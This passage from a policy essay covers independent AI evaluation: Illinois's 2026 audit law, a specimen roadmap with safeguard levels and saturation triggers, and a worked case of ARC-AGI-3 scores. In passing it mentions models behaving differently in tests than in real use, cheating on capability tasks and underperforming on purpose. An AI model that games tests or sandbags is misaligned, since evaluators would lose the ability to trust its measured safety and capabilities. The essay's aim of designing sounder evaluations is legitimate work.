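Illinois has come closest, becoming in July 2026 the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the requirement covers developers that make the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Annual audits start in 2028. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and the publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

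But the auditor checks only whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls to do so, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor does not have to measure how dangerous a model is, so a developer with undemanding safety rules could presumably pass by following them carefully. The penalties are also small for the companies the duty covers: $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of revenue, and $3 million for a later one, which is at most 0.6%.

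The law could still help a roadmap indirectly. Developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new or substantially changed model, summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. If a developer included the roadmap's tests in its framework, an auditor would have something definite to check. Journalists and customers could also see when a developer left the tests out. A legislature could name the tests in the law itself, but it would then have to let the evaluator update them without a new vote.

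Most other places offer less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on AI, of which 90 rely on self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party, with some allowing both. Independent evaluation was most common in financial supervision and data protection, where regulators already had experience with outside assessors. An AI evaluator might therefore gain influence sooner through banks' rules for their suppliers than through a general AI law.

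### A specimen roadmap

The following example plan covers AI agents that can use a company's files and software. No evaluator has adopted it, and its numbers only illustrate the kind of rule a roadmap would need.

| Part of the roadmap | Tests of safeguards | Dangerous capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, announced 12 months ahead | Protecting confidential files, respecting warnings and reporting mistakes honestly | Attacking a company's computer network |
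| Level, announced six months ahead | 95% for safety and 80% for completed work | A described ability, such as carrying out a whole attack without human help |
| Test items | Unpublished, from a published range, with new items in each round | Unpublished, with only a general description of the range |
| Fixed review date | Every six months | Every six months |
| Saturation trigger | Models from two developers reach the required level | Any model completes 30% of the tasks |
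| Retirement rule | Stop using the test to rank models when the successor starts, but keep it to catch old faults | Stop using the test as evidence that a model is harmless once any model completes half of it |

The level for safeguards would separate the two OpenAI models in *DEPUTYBENCH*. GPT-6.1 Sol would pass at that test's third level, with scores of 0.99 for safety and 0.80 for completion. GPT-6 Astra would fail because it scored 0.72 for completion, even though it was just as safe.

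The level for dangerous capabilities is described as an ability rather than as a percentage score, because the same percentage means something different when the tasks become harder. The evaluator would have to decide whether each new set of tasks still tested the same ability, and explain that decision.

The plan also needs a rule for doubtful results. For safeguards, the evaluator could call a score provisional if behaviour in tests and in comparable real use differed by more than ten percentage points. This rule would be demanding, since all six models in the OpenAI study would have exceeded the limit, and it would require data on real use that only developers have. For dangerous capabilities, the evaluator could publish two results, one counting cheating as success and the other counting it as failure, and base safeguards on the higher one until it had resolved the difference.

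### The trigger applied to ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a good case for testing the saturation trigger, because its scores rose quickly and their dates are known. It does not measure dangerous capabilities, but an evaluation that does would have the same problem if it saturated this fast.

ARC Prize launched the test on 25 March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, so the 30% trigger would have fired after four months. The fixed review would have followed in late September, by which time GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%. GPT-6.2 had reached 100% by November.

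The next table assumes that a successor needs eight months, the time ARC Prize took from the preview of ARC-AGI-3 to its launch.

| Start of work on the successor | Successor ready | Wait after the first score of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | late November 2026 | a few weeks at most |
| 30% trigger, July 2026 | March 2027 | about four months |
| Six-month review, September 2026 | May 2027 | about six months |

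The trigger would have come two months before the fixed date, but still too late. A lower trigger would probably not have helped much, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in its official July result. To avoid a gap, ARC Prize needed to have a successor well under way when it launched ARC-AGI-3. It had started on one by then, but had not settled the successor's subject by September.

For a capability that is improving quickly, the evaluator should build the next test in advance and use the trigger only to decide when to release it. The evaluator would have to keep at least one unpublished test in reserve and pay for it before knowing when it would be needed. It would also have to run the reserve test privately on new models, since they might solve it before its release.

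The trigger must also specify the test conditions, because GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. An evaluator that had not chosen a harness in advance could argue afterwards that the test was still useful or that it was no longer useful. The waiting times in the table are also uncertain, because the 100% score may not come from the standard harness.

ARC-AGI-3 would not have been ready for complete retirement in November, because it still distinguished weaker models from the leaders. But under the retirement rule for capabilities, a low score would no longer have counted after September as evidence that a model lacked the ability. A model might have scored badly because its harness was unsuitable or because it underperformed, and the evaluator would have needed other tests to find out.
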